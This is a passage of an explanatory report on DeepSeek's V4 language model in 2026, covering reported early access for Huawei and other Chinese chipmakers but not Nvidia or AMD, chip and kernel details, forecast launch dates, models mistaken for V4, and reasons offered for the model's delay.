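# DeepSeek V4: early access for Huawei, none for Nvidia, and what followed in 2026

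## Why chipmakers see AI models before release

DeepSeek V4 is a family of large language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting it a piece at a time. The Chinese company DeepSeek released it in preview on 24 April 2026. The models have open weights, meaning that DeepSeek published the numbers they learned in training, so anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. Two months before the release, Reuters reported that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers already had V4 and that the American firms Nvidia and AMD did not.

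This was news because it departed from the usual practice. According to the Reuters story, carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, AI developers typically give Nvidia, AMD and other leading chipmakers a version of a major model before launch, so that it runs efficiently on widely used hardware. This early access gives chipmakers time to tune their software. They usually aim for Day-0 support, meaning software that runs the new model on a given chip on the day of release. The chipmaker can then sell to customers who want the model at once, and the developer avoids a launch at which the model is slow or broken on other people's machines. Developers of open-weight models have more reason to care, since outsiders often run those models on their own hardware.

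### DeepSeek before V4

DeepSeek is a company of about 400 people in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer, started it in July 2023 with the fund's money. By then Liang had been buying Nvidia chips for years, reportedly including 10,000 of the A100 model before the United States restricted sales to China.

DeepSeek released its V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters, in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1 for free. R1 was V3's base model with further training in step-by-step reasoning. Within a week DeepSeek's app led the US download chart, and on 27 January Nvidia's share price fell by more than a sixth. DeepSeek then released V3.1 in August 2025, an experimental V3.2-Exp in September and V3.2 on 1 December. By February 2026 users had downloaded its models more than 75 million times from Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. DeepSeek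 had worked closely with Nvidia's technical staff in the past, according to the same Reuters story, which gives no details.

### Training, inference and memory

A language model handles text as tokens, fragments that average a little less than a word. Pre-training, the first and most compute-heavy stage, runs trillions of tokens through the model and adjusts its parameters until it predicts the next token well. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning, shapes how the model answers and acts. R1 has the same architecture as V3 but different post-training, so software that could run V3 could also run R1. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers.

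Inference has two phases, which strain different parts of a chip. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), a benchmark report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, explains that in prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of a request in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. In decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time, and for each new token it must load the KV cache, the stored record of earlier text, from memory. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of users.

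By a rough calculation, when an Nvidia H200 chip decodes for one user, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. The chip can read 4.8 trillion bytes a second from memory and carry out about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, or about 400 operations for every byte. But producing a token takes only two operations (a multiplication and an addition) on each parameter the chip reads, and an 8-bit parameter is one byte. Operators reduce the idle time by serving many users in one batch, so that the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. Batching doesn't save reads of the KV caches in this way, because each user has a separate one.

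So a chip with fast arithmetic and slow memory can be good at prefill and poor at decode. Huawei has built a product line around this difference. In the conference speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Huawei executive Eric Xu (2025) presented the Ascend 950PR, which has cheaper and slower memory, as a chip for prefill, and the Ascend 950DT as a chip for decode and training. Like decode, training needs fast memory and fast links, because the chips have to store intermediate results, calculate corrections to the parameters and exchange those corrections with one another. Training also needs software for the corrections that inference never uses, so a chip may be able to serve a model on the day of release and still be unfit to train it.

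V3 and its successors are mixture-of-experts models. Many of their layers contain a large number of sub-networks, called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token. V3 has 256 experts in each such layer, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers from Huawei and SiliconFlow. The paper's simpler example is the French model Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8 experts per token, so only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters are active at a time. The design saves arithmetic but not memory, because the model may need any of the experts for the next token.

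Operators therefore use expert parallelism, spreading the experts over many chips, which must then exchange data at every expert layer. Zuo and colleagues spread R1 over 320 processor dies, with a single expert on each. Every chip may have to send data to every other, which Patel and colleagues note is more demanding than simpler communication patterns. The links between chips can then limit the whole system's speed, however fast the chips are.

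### The chips

Much of the recent gain in chip speed comes from storing numbers in fewer bits. The FP8 and FP4 formats use 8 and 4 bits per number instead of the older 16. This saves memory, and also time on chips with circuits for these formats, but it adds rounding error. Nvidia's version of FP4 limits the error by giving each block of 16 values a shared 8-bit scale, so each value takes about 4.5 bits in total. In an article on its Blackwell Ultra chip, Nvidia says the format uses about 1.8 times less memory than FP8 and often loses less than 1% in accuracy. AMD and Huawei support MXFP4, an open standard that also gives each block of values a shared scale.

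The table gives peak speeds in PFLOPS (thousands of trillions of operations a second). All are "dense" figures. Chipmakers also advertise figures up to twice as high, which assume that half the values in a calculation are zero and can be skipped.

| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak FP8 | Peak FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 (Hopper generation) | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 2.0 | none |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 5 | 10 |
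| Nvidia Blackwell Ultra | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 5 | 15 |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 5 | 10.1 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | none | none |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 0.92 | 1.78 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 0.80 | 1.56 |

The Blackwell rows come from the same article, the H200 row from Nvidia's product page, and the MI355X row from AMD's product page. The 950DT row is one eighth of the total that Huawei's *Atlas 650E Server Specifications* gives for a server with eight of the chips. The 950PR row comes from Huawei's white paper, as quoted by Lockwood, who keeps a reference site on computing hardware. The 910C row comes from the trade site Tom's Hardware.

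Huawei's individual chips are well behind Nvidia's. Xu gave a figure of 300 PFLOPS for a machine with 384 910C chips, which works out to about 0.78 PFLOPS per chip with 16-bit numbers. SemiAnalysis put the 910C at a third of a Blackwell's performance. Huawei compensates by using more chips. It calls the 384-chip machine a supernode, meaning many Ascend chips connected by links fast enough for them to work as one computer.

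The research group Epoch AI points out that the two 950 chips share a compute die but differ in their memory. On the table's figures, the 950PR can do about 570 FP8 operations for each byte it reads and the 950DT about 200, so the 950PR suits prefill and the 950DT suits decode.

Huawei sells several versions of its 950 chips, so a single figure may not apply to all of them. In September 2025 Xu promised 144 GB for the 950DT and round figures of 1 and 2 PFLOPS for both chips. Lockwood's list includes a 950DT that reaches those numbers, but the eight-chip server has a slower version with 96 GB. The first card with a 950PR, the Atlas 350, went on sale on 20 March 2026 with 112 GB and 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4. Huawei had scheduled the 950DT for the last quarter of that year.

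Since October 2022, US export rules have barred China from buying Nvidia's best AI chips. Nvidia responded with weaker versions for Chinese customers, including the H800 and later the H20. DeepSeek ran V3 and R1 on the H800. The US extended the rules to cover the H800 in 2023. In 2025 it allowed shipments of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 to resume.

### Kernels

A chip's peak figures describe what its circuits could do, but the performance a user gets depends on kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the chip, such as multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers). Matrix multiplication makes up most of a language model's work.

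Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers takes 137 billion operations, because each number in the result is a sum of 4,096 products. An H200 running at its 16-bit peak could finish in 0.14 milliseconds. But if the only available kernel were a general fallback of the simplest kind, it would compute each result separately, reading a row of one matrix and a column of the other each time, 16 kilobytes in all. For 16.8 million results it would read 275 gigabytes, which takes 57 milliseconds at the chip's memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second.

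A tuned kernel loads strips of both matrices into the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units and computes the results in tiles of 128 by 128, so each number it fetches is used for 128 results instead of one. This reduces traffic to 2.1 gigabytes and the time to 0.45 milliseconds. Neighbouring tiles can also share data through the chip's cache, which cuts traffic further, until speed is limited by arithmetic rather than memory. The tuned kernel is as much as 400 times faster and gives the same answer, up to rounding.

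This calculation is theoretical and overstates the tuned kernel's advantage. Caches also speed up the naive version, and few real fallbacks are so crude. A more likely problem is that the fallback doesn't use the chip's special matrix units. The H200's ordinary units perform 67 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so the same job would take at least 2 milliseconds, about 15 times the minimum. Tuned kernels also don't quite reach the peak. Zuo and colleagues measured theirs at 77 to 83% of it on Huawei's chips.

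The best tile size and order of work depend on the chip. Ascend chips have one unit for matrices, another for simpler operations and an engine that moves data between memories, and a good kernel keeps all of them busy. The details also change between generations from the same maker. According to Tom's Hardware, the 950 chips fetch memory in pieces of 128 bytes, where the older Ascends fetched 512, and they have a new instruction set. Kernels that Huawei's engineers had optimized for the 910C would therefore need changes to run well on the 950.

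New model designs can also require new kernels. V3.2-Exp introduced sparse attention, in which the model selects the earlier tokens that matter and ignores the rest. A kernel for ordinary attention reads the entire KV cache, so it would lose the savings that sparse attention was designed to provide. V3.2-Exp needed kernels that read only the selected entries, which are scattered through the cache.

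Programmers write and run kernels through a software platform, and each chipmaker has its own. Nvidia's is CUDA, which is nearly two decades old and has ready-made libraries for common operations and for communication between chips. AMD's is ROCm, and Huawei's is CANN. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes CANN as comprising a library of kernels, a compiler, a communication library and the software that runs programs on the chip. An adapter links CANN to PyTorch, the framework in which most researchers write their models, by matching each PyTorch operation to a CANN kernel. If an operation has no good match, the model runs slowly or fails.

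### What several weeks of early access buy

A chipmaker's engineers first get an unreleased model running, using fallback kernels if necessary, and compare its output with the developer's. They time each operation and write or tune kernels for the slow ones, often fusing several into one so that intermediate results don't go back to main memory. Next, they adapt the model to the number formats the chip supports. The 910C has no FP8, for instance, so Zuo and colleagues converted R1 to 8-bit integers and tested it on 16 benchmarks to make sure its accuracy hadn't dropped. The engineers also decide how many chips to spread the experts over.

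All this helps customers only once it reaches the programs they use to serve models, chiefly the open-source vLLM and SGLang. In February 2026, eight months after AMD's MI355X came out, Patel and colleagues found that the current official vLLM release crashed on it, and they had to use an older version that AMD maintained separately. Ascend chips depend on a separate vLLM plug-in with its own attention kernels and model code, and *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* describes the plug-in as partly matching the CUDA version's features.

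With R1, Huawei did much of this work after the launch. Xu recalled that its research teams worked from January to the end of April 2025 to make inference on the 910B and 910C meet customers' needs. By June, Zuo and colleagues reported 1,943 tokens a second per chip in decode, and more output per unit of peak compute than published results for Nvidia's H100 and H800. These are Huawei's own measurements. Early access lets a chipmaker do the first weeks of such work before the launch, when no customer is waiting.

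How much speed a chip can gain from software work depends on how mature its software already is. Patel and colleagues tracked R1 on several chips and found that AMD's throughput nearly doubled in under two months through software alone, a year after the model's release. Performance on the H200 with Nvidia's own serving software did not change in four months because it had been close to the theoretical limit from the start. But R1 was familiar by then, and even Nvidia may have to write new kernels for a new architecture.

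Open weights also limit the value of a head start, since a chipmaker without early access can begin tuning on release day. Catching up may be getting faster. Ben Bajarin, head of the research firm Creative Strategies, told Reuters that AI coding tools had cut tuning time "from months to weeks".

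## The report that Nvidia and AMD were refused early access

Reuters broke the story on 25 February 2026 in *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia* (2026). The reporters, Krystal Hu, Stephen Nellis and Fanny Potkin, relied on two unnamed people "familiar with the matter", who said DeepSeek had not shown V4 to US chipmakers for performance tuning. They said it had instead given V4 to Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, with a head start of several weeks.

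Nobody confirmed any of this on the record. Nvidia and AMD declined to comment, DeepSeek and Huawei did not reply, and Reuters said it could not immediately determine the reason for the decision. Reuters also did not indicate where its two sources worked, so it is unclear how much they knew about each company. Someone at Nvidia, for example, would know that Nvidia had received nothing but might know little about what Huawei had received. Reuters cited a senior Trump administration official only for a separate allegation, that DeepSeek had trained the model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

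The claim was narrower than many retellings of it. Reuters wrote that DeepSeek "did not provide access" to Nvidia and AMD, but did not report that either company had asked for a copy, so "refused" goes a little further than the evidence. The claim also covers only the time up to 25 February. People had expected V4 around the Lunar New Year, on 17 February, so the two sources may have thought the launch was close. It was still eight weeks away, and DeepSeek could have given Nvidia a copy in March or April without making the story wrong. Because of the delay, any chipmaker that had V4 by 25 February had at least eight weeks to work on it before the launch.

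Huawei was the only Chinese chipmaker that Reuters named. A few days later, the Financial Times also named Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips. PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Poised to Unveil Latest AI Model* dates the Financial Times report to 27 February, while Hwang, of the Korean site Digital Today, dates it to 28 February. Two people told the newspaper that DeepSeek had worked with Huawei and Cambricon to optimize V4 for their newest chips. None of the three companies responded to requests for comment, according to TechNode. The report supports the Reuters account of early access for Chinese chipmakers, since Huawei and Cambricon could hardly have tuned their software for V4 without a copy, or at least a detailed description, but it doesn't show whether Nvidia had one. The Financial Times may have spoken to the same two people as Reuters.

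### What came out later

On 3 April The Information, a US technology news site, reported that V4 would be able to run on Huawei's latest chips. Two people close to DeepSeek said it had spent the past few months working directly with Huawei and Cambricon to rewrite parts of the model's code and test it, according to Reuters' summary, *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026). That is longer than the "several weeks" in the February story, but both can be right if the joint work began before DeepSeek had a nearly finished model to hand over.

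The Information may also have independently reported Nvidia's exclusion. The Decoder's *Deepseek v4 will reportedly run entirely on Huawei chips*, a short summary of The Information's article, states that Nvidia got no early access and that only Chinese chip companies did. If The Information confirmed this itself, Nvidia still had no access three weeks before the launch. But The Decoder doesn't attribute the statement to anyone, and The Information may have been repeating Reuters. When Reuters summarized the same article, it cited only its own February story for the withholding, which would be odd if a competitor had just confirmed it.

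Huawei first commented publicly on 24 April, a few hours after the release. Chow and Chen, in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*, reported that Huawei said on a livestream that it had collaborated closely with DeepSeek before the release and that this had "significantly improved" inference on its chips. Baptista, a Reuters correspondent, quoted a Huawei statement crediting "close technical collaboration" for V4 support across its supernodes. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) listed the supported products, which included two older Ascend lines as well as the 950.

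Huawei's statement is the best evidence for any part of the story, because it comes from a named company that took part. Huawei had an obvious interest in advertising its closeness to DeepSeek, but its software supports the statement. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) found that Huawei had working, optimized inference software for V4 on the day of release. That would have been very hard without advance work, because V4's architecture was new.

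Other Chinese chipmakers also supported V4 on the day it was released. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists Hygon and Moore Threads, along with several others that supported only Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models. Some of them presumably had early copies, but release-day support doesn't prove early access, because V4 also ran on Nvidia's chips that day.

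It did so through the open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang. V4 keeps its record of earlier text in three kinds of cache, and LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026), a post from the organization behind SGLang, describes a new caching system that its developers built to manage them. The post ends by thanking DeepSeek for "the Day-0 collaboration", and the vLLM team thanked DeepSeek's leadership for "their trust and support". Neither team said when DeepSeek shared anything, but both very probably knew the design before the launch. The vLLM team wrote its first version mainly for Nvidia's chips. So even if DeepSeek gave Nvidia nothing, it seems to have helped the people who write much of the software that Nvidia's customers use.

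The chipmakers' own software looked less prepared. Shan and colleagues found that TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving program, could not run the larger V4-Pro correctly by default for over a week, because one kernel was written for the dimensions of the smaller model. On AMD's MI355X, users got one or two tokens a second at first. One would expect such problems if the companies had no early copy, but they are weak evidence of that. Shan and colleagues attributed AMD's trouble to immature software, and the Nvidia bug was a simple one that its engineers missed even after the release.

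DeepSeek, Nvidia and AMD do not seem to have addressed the claim directly since. In April, AFP's *Waiting for DeepSeek* reported that neither DeepSeek nor Huawei was able to comment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, came closest in a podcast interview that month, when he said that the day DeepSeek "comes out on Huawei first" would be "a horrible outcome for our nation", according to GDN Online. He was warning about the future, and one can't tell from the remark whether Nvidia had seen V4. Nvidia's launch post about V4 doesn't mention early access.

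Huawei's early access is therefore well established, but only Reuters and perhaps The Information reported that Nvidia, and by implication AMD, was excluded. Only Reuters reported how long Huawei's head start was.

### Withholding a copy and shutting out users

Much of the coverage conflated three separate acts: withholding an unreleased copy of V4 from Nvidia, tuning V4 for Huawei's chips, and trying to stop people from running V4 on Nvidia's chips. Reuters reported that DeepSeek had withheld the copy. The Financial Times, The Information and Huawei described the tuning. DeepSeek made it impossible to bar Nvidia users when it published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets companies freely use, modify and commercialize the models, as Reuters noted on 29 April.

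The trade site Techstrong, in *DeepSeek Favors Domestic Chips for V4 Launch, Sidelining U.S. Giants*, wrote of "exclusive early access" and of DeepSeek "freezing out" US chipmakers, which sounds like more than a late delivery. The Information had written that V4 would be *able* to run on Huawei's chips, but The Decoder's headline said it would run *entirely* on them. On launch day, The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* stated as fact that DeepSeek had withheld early access. The sentence just before it cited Reuters and The Information for DeepSeek's work with Huawei and Cambricon, so a reader could easily assume that the same sources supported both claims. *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing* was more careful, saying that DeepSeek had "not yet" given Nvidia or AMD that opportunity.

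Nvidia was offering V4 to its own customers. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) gives the same release date, 23 April, for Nvidia's developer site and Hugging Face, presumably because it was still the 23rd in the United States. Nvidia also had a packaged version ready for download. At most, DeepSeek denied Nvidia a head start.

### Possible reasons

DeepSeek has not given its reasons, so every proposed reason is inferred from circumstances. Most of them explain why DeepSeek would work with Huawei but not why it would leave Nvidia out, which is harder to explain because sending Nvidia a copy as well would have taken little effort.

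Government pressure was the first explanation suggested. Ben Bajarin, the outside analyst who expected little harm to Nvidia and AMD, told Reuters that the move was probably part of a wider effort by Beijing to put American chips and models at a disadvantage in China. Reuters did not attribute this view to its two sources. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* describes V4 as optimized for Huawei's chips "reportedly at Beijing's direction", but that claim is about the optimization, not the decision to withhold early access from Nvidia and AMD.

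Beijing wanted Chinese labs to use Chinese chips, and it blocked imports of Nvidia's H20 in 2025. The same year, DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, according to a Financial Times story relayed in Reuters' *DeepSeek's launch of new AI model delayed by Huawei chip issues*. Officials could plausibly have had a view on who saw V4 first, but none of these accounts cites an official, a document or a DeepSeek employee for an instruction about early access.

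There is better evidence that DeepSeek was short of Nvidia chips. At launch, DeepSeek blamed V4-Pro's high price and limited availability on "constraints in high-end compute capacity", and said that the price could fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 supernodes were available in quantity. Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in January, but Nvidia had not shipped any by the end of April because the two governments disagreed about the terms. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) says that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". A lab in that position needs its model to run well on Huawei's chips from the first day. This reason overlaps with government pressure, because Beijing's ban on the H20 contributed to the shortage.

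Scarcity also suggests that DeepSeek may have left Nvidia out simply because it needed Huawei's help and did not need Nvidia's. DeepSeek writes its own kernels for Nvidia chips. The version of V4 that LMSYS had running at launch used two of DeepSeek's kernel libraries, FlashMLA and DeepGEMM, on Nvidia hardware. DeepSeek did not release Ascend versions of those libraries until 30 September, five months later. If this explanation is right, the decision may not have been aimed at Nvidia. This is also speculation, and it explains AMD's exclusion less well, because support for AMD's chips would plainly have benefited from the extra weeks.

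A commercial partnership is also a plausible explanation. Shan and Patel describe a trade in which DeepSeek gets chips and Huawei gets a leading lab to prove that its chips are good. The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* cites two people who say Liang Wenfeng told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority, and that Huawei might start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter. DeepSeek would naturally give such an important supplier early access to V4. But an exclusive deal doesn't fit the reporting, because Huawei's rival Cambricon was also working on V4.

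The remaining possible motive is concealment. The US official in the February story also told Reuters that DeepSeek might remove technical signs of American chips from V4 and claim to have trained it on Huawei's. If DeepSeek did have something to hide, Nvidia's engineers were among the people most likely to notice, which would be a reason to keep the model from them. Reuters did not make this connection, and withholding an early copy could have delayed a discovery only until DeepSeek published the weights for everyone, including Nvidia, two months later. Will DePue examined the weights and reported traces of Blackwell chips in V4-Flash in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* in November 2026.

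## The launch dates that were forecast and the actual release

DeepSeek released V4 more than nine weeks after the first date forecast for it. Journalists and insiders made at least six forecasts between January and April, and DeepSeek does not seem to have publicly confirmed any of them.

The first forecast came on 9 January, in an article by The Information (2026) about V4's coding ability. Its two sources expected a launch around the Lunar New Year in mid-February, though Hwang noted the article's warning that the schedule could change. Sharma (2026), in *DeepSeek to launch new AI model focused on coding in February*, relayed the forecast for Reuters the same day but could not verify it. According to *A year on from DeepSeek shock*, a Reuters story from 12 February carried by DZRH, DeepSeek was still preparing the release five days before the holiday.

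When the holiday passed without a release, the Financial Times forecast a launch in the first week of March. V4 didn't appear then either, and in mid-March the Chinese outlet Whale Lab forecast an April release, according to TechBriefly (2026). On 3 April, The Information wrote that the launch was likely "in the next few weeks".

Later that month the forecasts became more precise. Chuangzhiji, another Chinese outlet, reported that Liang Wenfeng had said in an internal communication that V4 would launch in late April, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release*. On Sunday 19 April, Yifan Zhang, a Princeton AI researcher who used to work at ByteDance, posted "V4, next week." on X. The post didn't mention DeepSeek, but people in the industry took it as a hint about the launch, according to CnTechPost's *DeepSeek V4 launch expected this week following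 researcher's tweet* (2026).

| Date of forecast (2026) | Source | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | The Information, from two unnamed people | Around the Lunar New Year, 17 February | Over nine weeks too early |
| 27 or 28 February | Financial Times, from two unnamed people | First week of March, before the Two Sessions | About seven weeks too early |
| Mid-March | Whale Lab | April | Correct |
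| 3 April | The Information | The next few weeks | Correct, three weeks later |
| About 10 April | Chuangzhiji, from an internal remark by Liang | Late April | Correct |
| 19 April | Yifan Zhang | The following week | Correct |
| 24 April | DeepSeek | | Preview release |

The later forecasts were made closer to the release, so they had less chance of being wrong. Only Chuangzhiji's traced back to a named person at DeepSeek, and it was a second-hand account of something Liang had said in private. Whale Lab correctly forecast April, but that may have been partly luck, because it also described V4 as multimodal and suggested that a model which turned out to be Xiaomi's might be an early version of V4.

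DeepSeek followed the April preview with newer versions in July and August, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (Willison, 2026). In its April release note, DeepSeek (2026) asked readers to "rely only on our official accounts for DeepSeek news".

### The Two Sessions

The political explanation given for the early-March forecast was the Two Sessions, the yearly meetings of China's legislature (the National People's Congress) and its political advisory body (the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference). The premier presents the government's plans for the year at these meetings. In 2026 the advisory body opened its session on 4 March and the legislature opened on 5 March. The legislature closed on 12 March after approving a new five-year plan, according to CCAS's *China's 2026 "Two Sessions"* (2026), a note from an Indian think tank.

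According to PYMNTS, the Financial Times wrote that DeepSeek had timed the launch ahead of the meetings, which could help establish the company as a national AI champion. PYMNTS attributes the launch plan to the newspaper's two sources, but the political timing only to the newspaper's article. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 tests China's AI ambitions against US rivals* attributes the national champion remark to unnamed analysts. Neither summary cites anyone at DeepSeek as the source for a political motive, and "timed ahead of" may have meant only that the launch would come first.

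V4 would have suited the occasion. In his speech of 5 March, *Report on the Work of the Government*, Premier Li (2026) promised support for integrated circuits (chips) and other "emerging pillar industries". He also promised to foster "embodied" AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines, according to extracts in Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown of Li Qiang's Work Report & 2026 Budgets Report* (2026). Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) lists semiconductors among the sectors where the government wanted breakthroughs.

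AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts 30 mentions of AI in the five-year plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The Strategist's *Key takeaways from China's Two Sessions* (2026) says that the work report and the draft plan both present AI as a source of economic growth and technological self-reliance, and that the work report promotes an "AI Plus" programme to spread AI across the economy. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that US chip controls have influenced the plan. Part of the government's response is to get more out of China's existing hardware, for instance by pooling computing power in a national network.

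V4's fit with government policy is weak evidence that DeepSeek chose the launch date for political reasons. A leading model that ran well on Huawei's chips would have been a good advertisement for that policy, but Beijing had been encouraging DeepSeek to use the chips since early 2025, according to the Financial Times, so a release in almost any month would have fitted.

V4 came out six weeks after the legislature's session closed. DeepSeek may still have aimed for the Two Sessions and missed. If it did, meeting that date was not essential, since Huawei already had a copy of V4 by late February and DeepSeek could have rushed out a rough preview. The early March target may also have fallen in the same week as the Two Sessions by coincidence. If DeepSeek had originally planned to launch in mid-February, as The Information's sources said, early March may have been its next target after a delay.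 The Financial Times's sources were also wrong about V4 being multimodal, so either they didn't know the plan well or it changed after they spoke.

### Models mistaken for V4

Before the release, people thought several times that they had found V4. TechBriefly reported that a "V4 Lite" appeared on DeepSeek's website on 9 March, and Dataconomy reported that it appeared only briefly. Both articles repeat Whale Lab's forecast in similar words, so they probably also share a source for the sighting. "V4 Lite" could have been an early name for V4-Flash, but DeepSeek does not seem to have explained it.

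Two days later an anonymous model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It was free, and its profile page listed a trillion parameters and a context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) of a million tokens. Chinese media expected similar figures for V4. In Reuters' tests, Hunter Alpha's replies described it as a Chinese model with training data up to May 2025, the same cutoff that DeepSeek's own chatbot gave. Reuters could not get it to identify its developer.

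The developer was Xiaomi, the Chinese maker of phones and electric cars. On 18 March its AI team said that Hunter Alpha was an early test build of its MiMo-V2-Pro model, according to a Reuters story published in The Standard, *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4 is revealed*. The team's head, Luo Fuli, had worked on R1 at DeepSeek. Developers often test models anonymously to get feedback from users who aren't influenced by the maker's name. In February another Chinese company, Zhipu, had tested part of its GLM-5 system on OpenRouter as "Pony Alpha" and acknowledged it as its own five days later.

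Whale Lab had also suggested that a second anonymous model on OpenRouter, Healer Alpha, might be V4. The Reuters story does not identify its maker, but the matching name makes Xiaomi the obvious guess. Healer Alpha is unlikely to have been V4, because it was billed as multimodal and V4 handled only text at release.

CnTechPost reported that DeepSeek added a "Quick Mode" and an "Expert Mode" to its website's chatbot on 8 April, and that many people in the industry supposed Expert Mode ran a lightweight test version of V4. This was more plausible than the OpenRouter theories, since DeepSeek ran the site and was about two weeks from launch, but the company does not seem to have confirmed it.

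### Explanations for the delay

DeepSeek took 16 months to get from V3 to V4, and V4's release slipped by about two months, from February to April 2026. The best-known explanation for the delays is that DeepSeek had trouble training on Huawei's chips. That could account for much of the 16-month gap, but it doesn't obviously explain the two-month slip.

That explanation comes from an August 2025 Financial Times report about a planned model called R2. Three people told the newspaper that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1's success, but that persistent technical problems during training forced it to return to Nvidia's. It kept Huawei's chips for inference, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). *DeepSeek delays new AI model amid Huawei chip issues* (2025) reports that these problems were the main reason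 R2 missed its planned May launch. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* adds that the team could not complete a successful training run even with Huawei's engineers on site.

Other outlets, including Semafor in *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025), repeated the story, but they were all summarizing the same report. Three sources are fairly good support for an account of this kind, but they were talking about R2. DeepSeek never released a model under that name, and it isn't clear how much of the work on R2 went into V4.

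ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) includes a translated passage in which Zhou Xinyu of 36Kr, a technology news outlet in Beijing, gives a more direct account of V4's delay. Zhou linked the delay to changes in decision-making at DeepSeek and to moving its training framework, the software that runs a training job across many chips, from Nvidia to Ascend. Zhou also reported "a relatively serious case of training failure" in mid-2025. An unnamed insider told 36Kr that DeepSeek was having to adapt to different chips at the time and that staff disagreed about the direction of training. The insider said that Liang also made his own demands and that the people doing the work found it hard to reach a compromise.

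That one insider is the only source for the reported internal disagreement. The training failure has better support, because its date roughly matches the Financial Times's account of R2, and the two outlets may well be describing the same event. But the translated passage doesn't explicitly state that the failed run was on Ascend chips or that the model was V4. ChinaTalk makes that connection in its own commentary, arguing that the pressure on DeepSeek to prove the worth of Chinese chips "probably led to a failed training run that delayed V4 by months".

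Another 36Kr article, from April, gives more technical detail. According to Index.vn's *After 15 months of silence* (2026), a summary of the article, DeepSeek spent nearly a year trying to train its next model on the 910C and ran into unstable training, frequent crashes in large runs and slow communication between chips. These problems are plausible, but the summary adds little to the case. Much of it repeats the Financial Times story, and it is not a careful source, since it attributes the report of official encouragement to Reuters in January 2025, the month R1 came out.

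The training failure is a poor explanation for the later slip from February to April 2026. By early January, DeepSeek employees were already comparing V4 with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models on coding, according to CGTN's *DeepSeek to launch coding-focused AI model, The Information reports* (2026). The version they tested may have been unfinished, but if it was good enough to compare with those models, it had presumably been through most of its pre-training. The remaining work would then have been mostly post-training, adapting the model to different chips, and preparing to serve it to users.

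The most common explanation for the last two months of the delay is that DeepSeek was adapting V4 to Huawei's Ascend chips. On the Sunday after the release, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said that DeepSeek had spent months reworking its software for Ascend rather than putting out new versions quickly, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account* (2026). The account has an obvious reason to present a late product as a step towards self-reliance, but its description agrees with what The Information's sources had said three weeks earlier.

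Two analysts outside the company had made similar guesses before the launch, without claiming inside knowledge. In an AFP story carried by The Standard (2026), Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research said that moving to domestic chips would take "substantial re-engineering" and could slow development. Stephen Wu, founder of the Carthage Capital fund, saw the wait as a sign of how hard it was to scale up advanced models without free access to Nvidia's best hardware.

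DeepSeek may also have lacked the computing power to serve a popular new model. In late March its service went down for nearly 12 hours, its longest outage, and it had to limit access to V4-Pro even after the launch. Core researchers had also left for companies including Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi, according to a list that ChinaTalk cites from Fan Jialai of the Shanghai news site The Paper. Some had worked on language models and others on multimodal systems, but ChinaTalk does not link any particular departure to the launch date.

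## The specifications reported in advance and the model released

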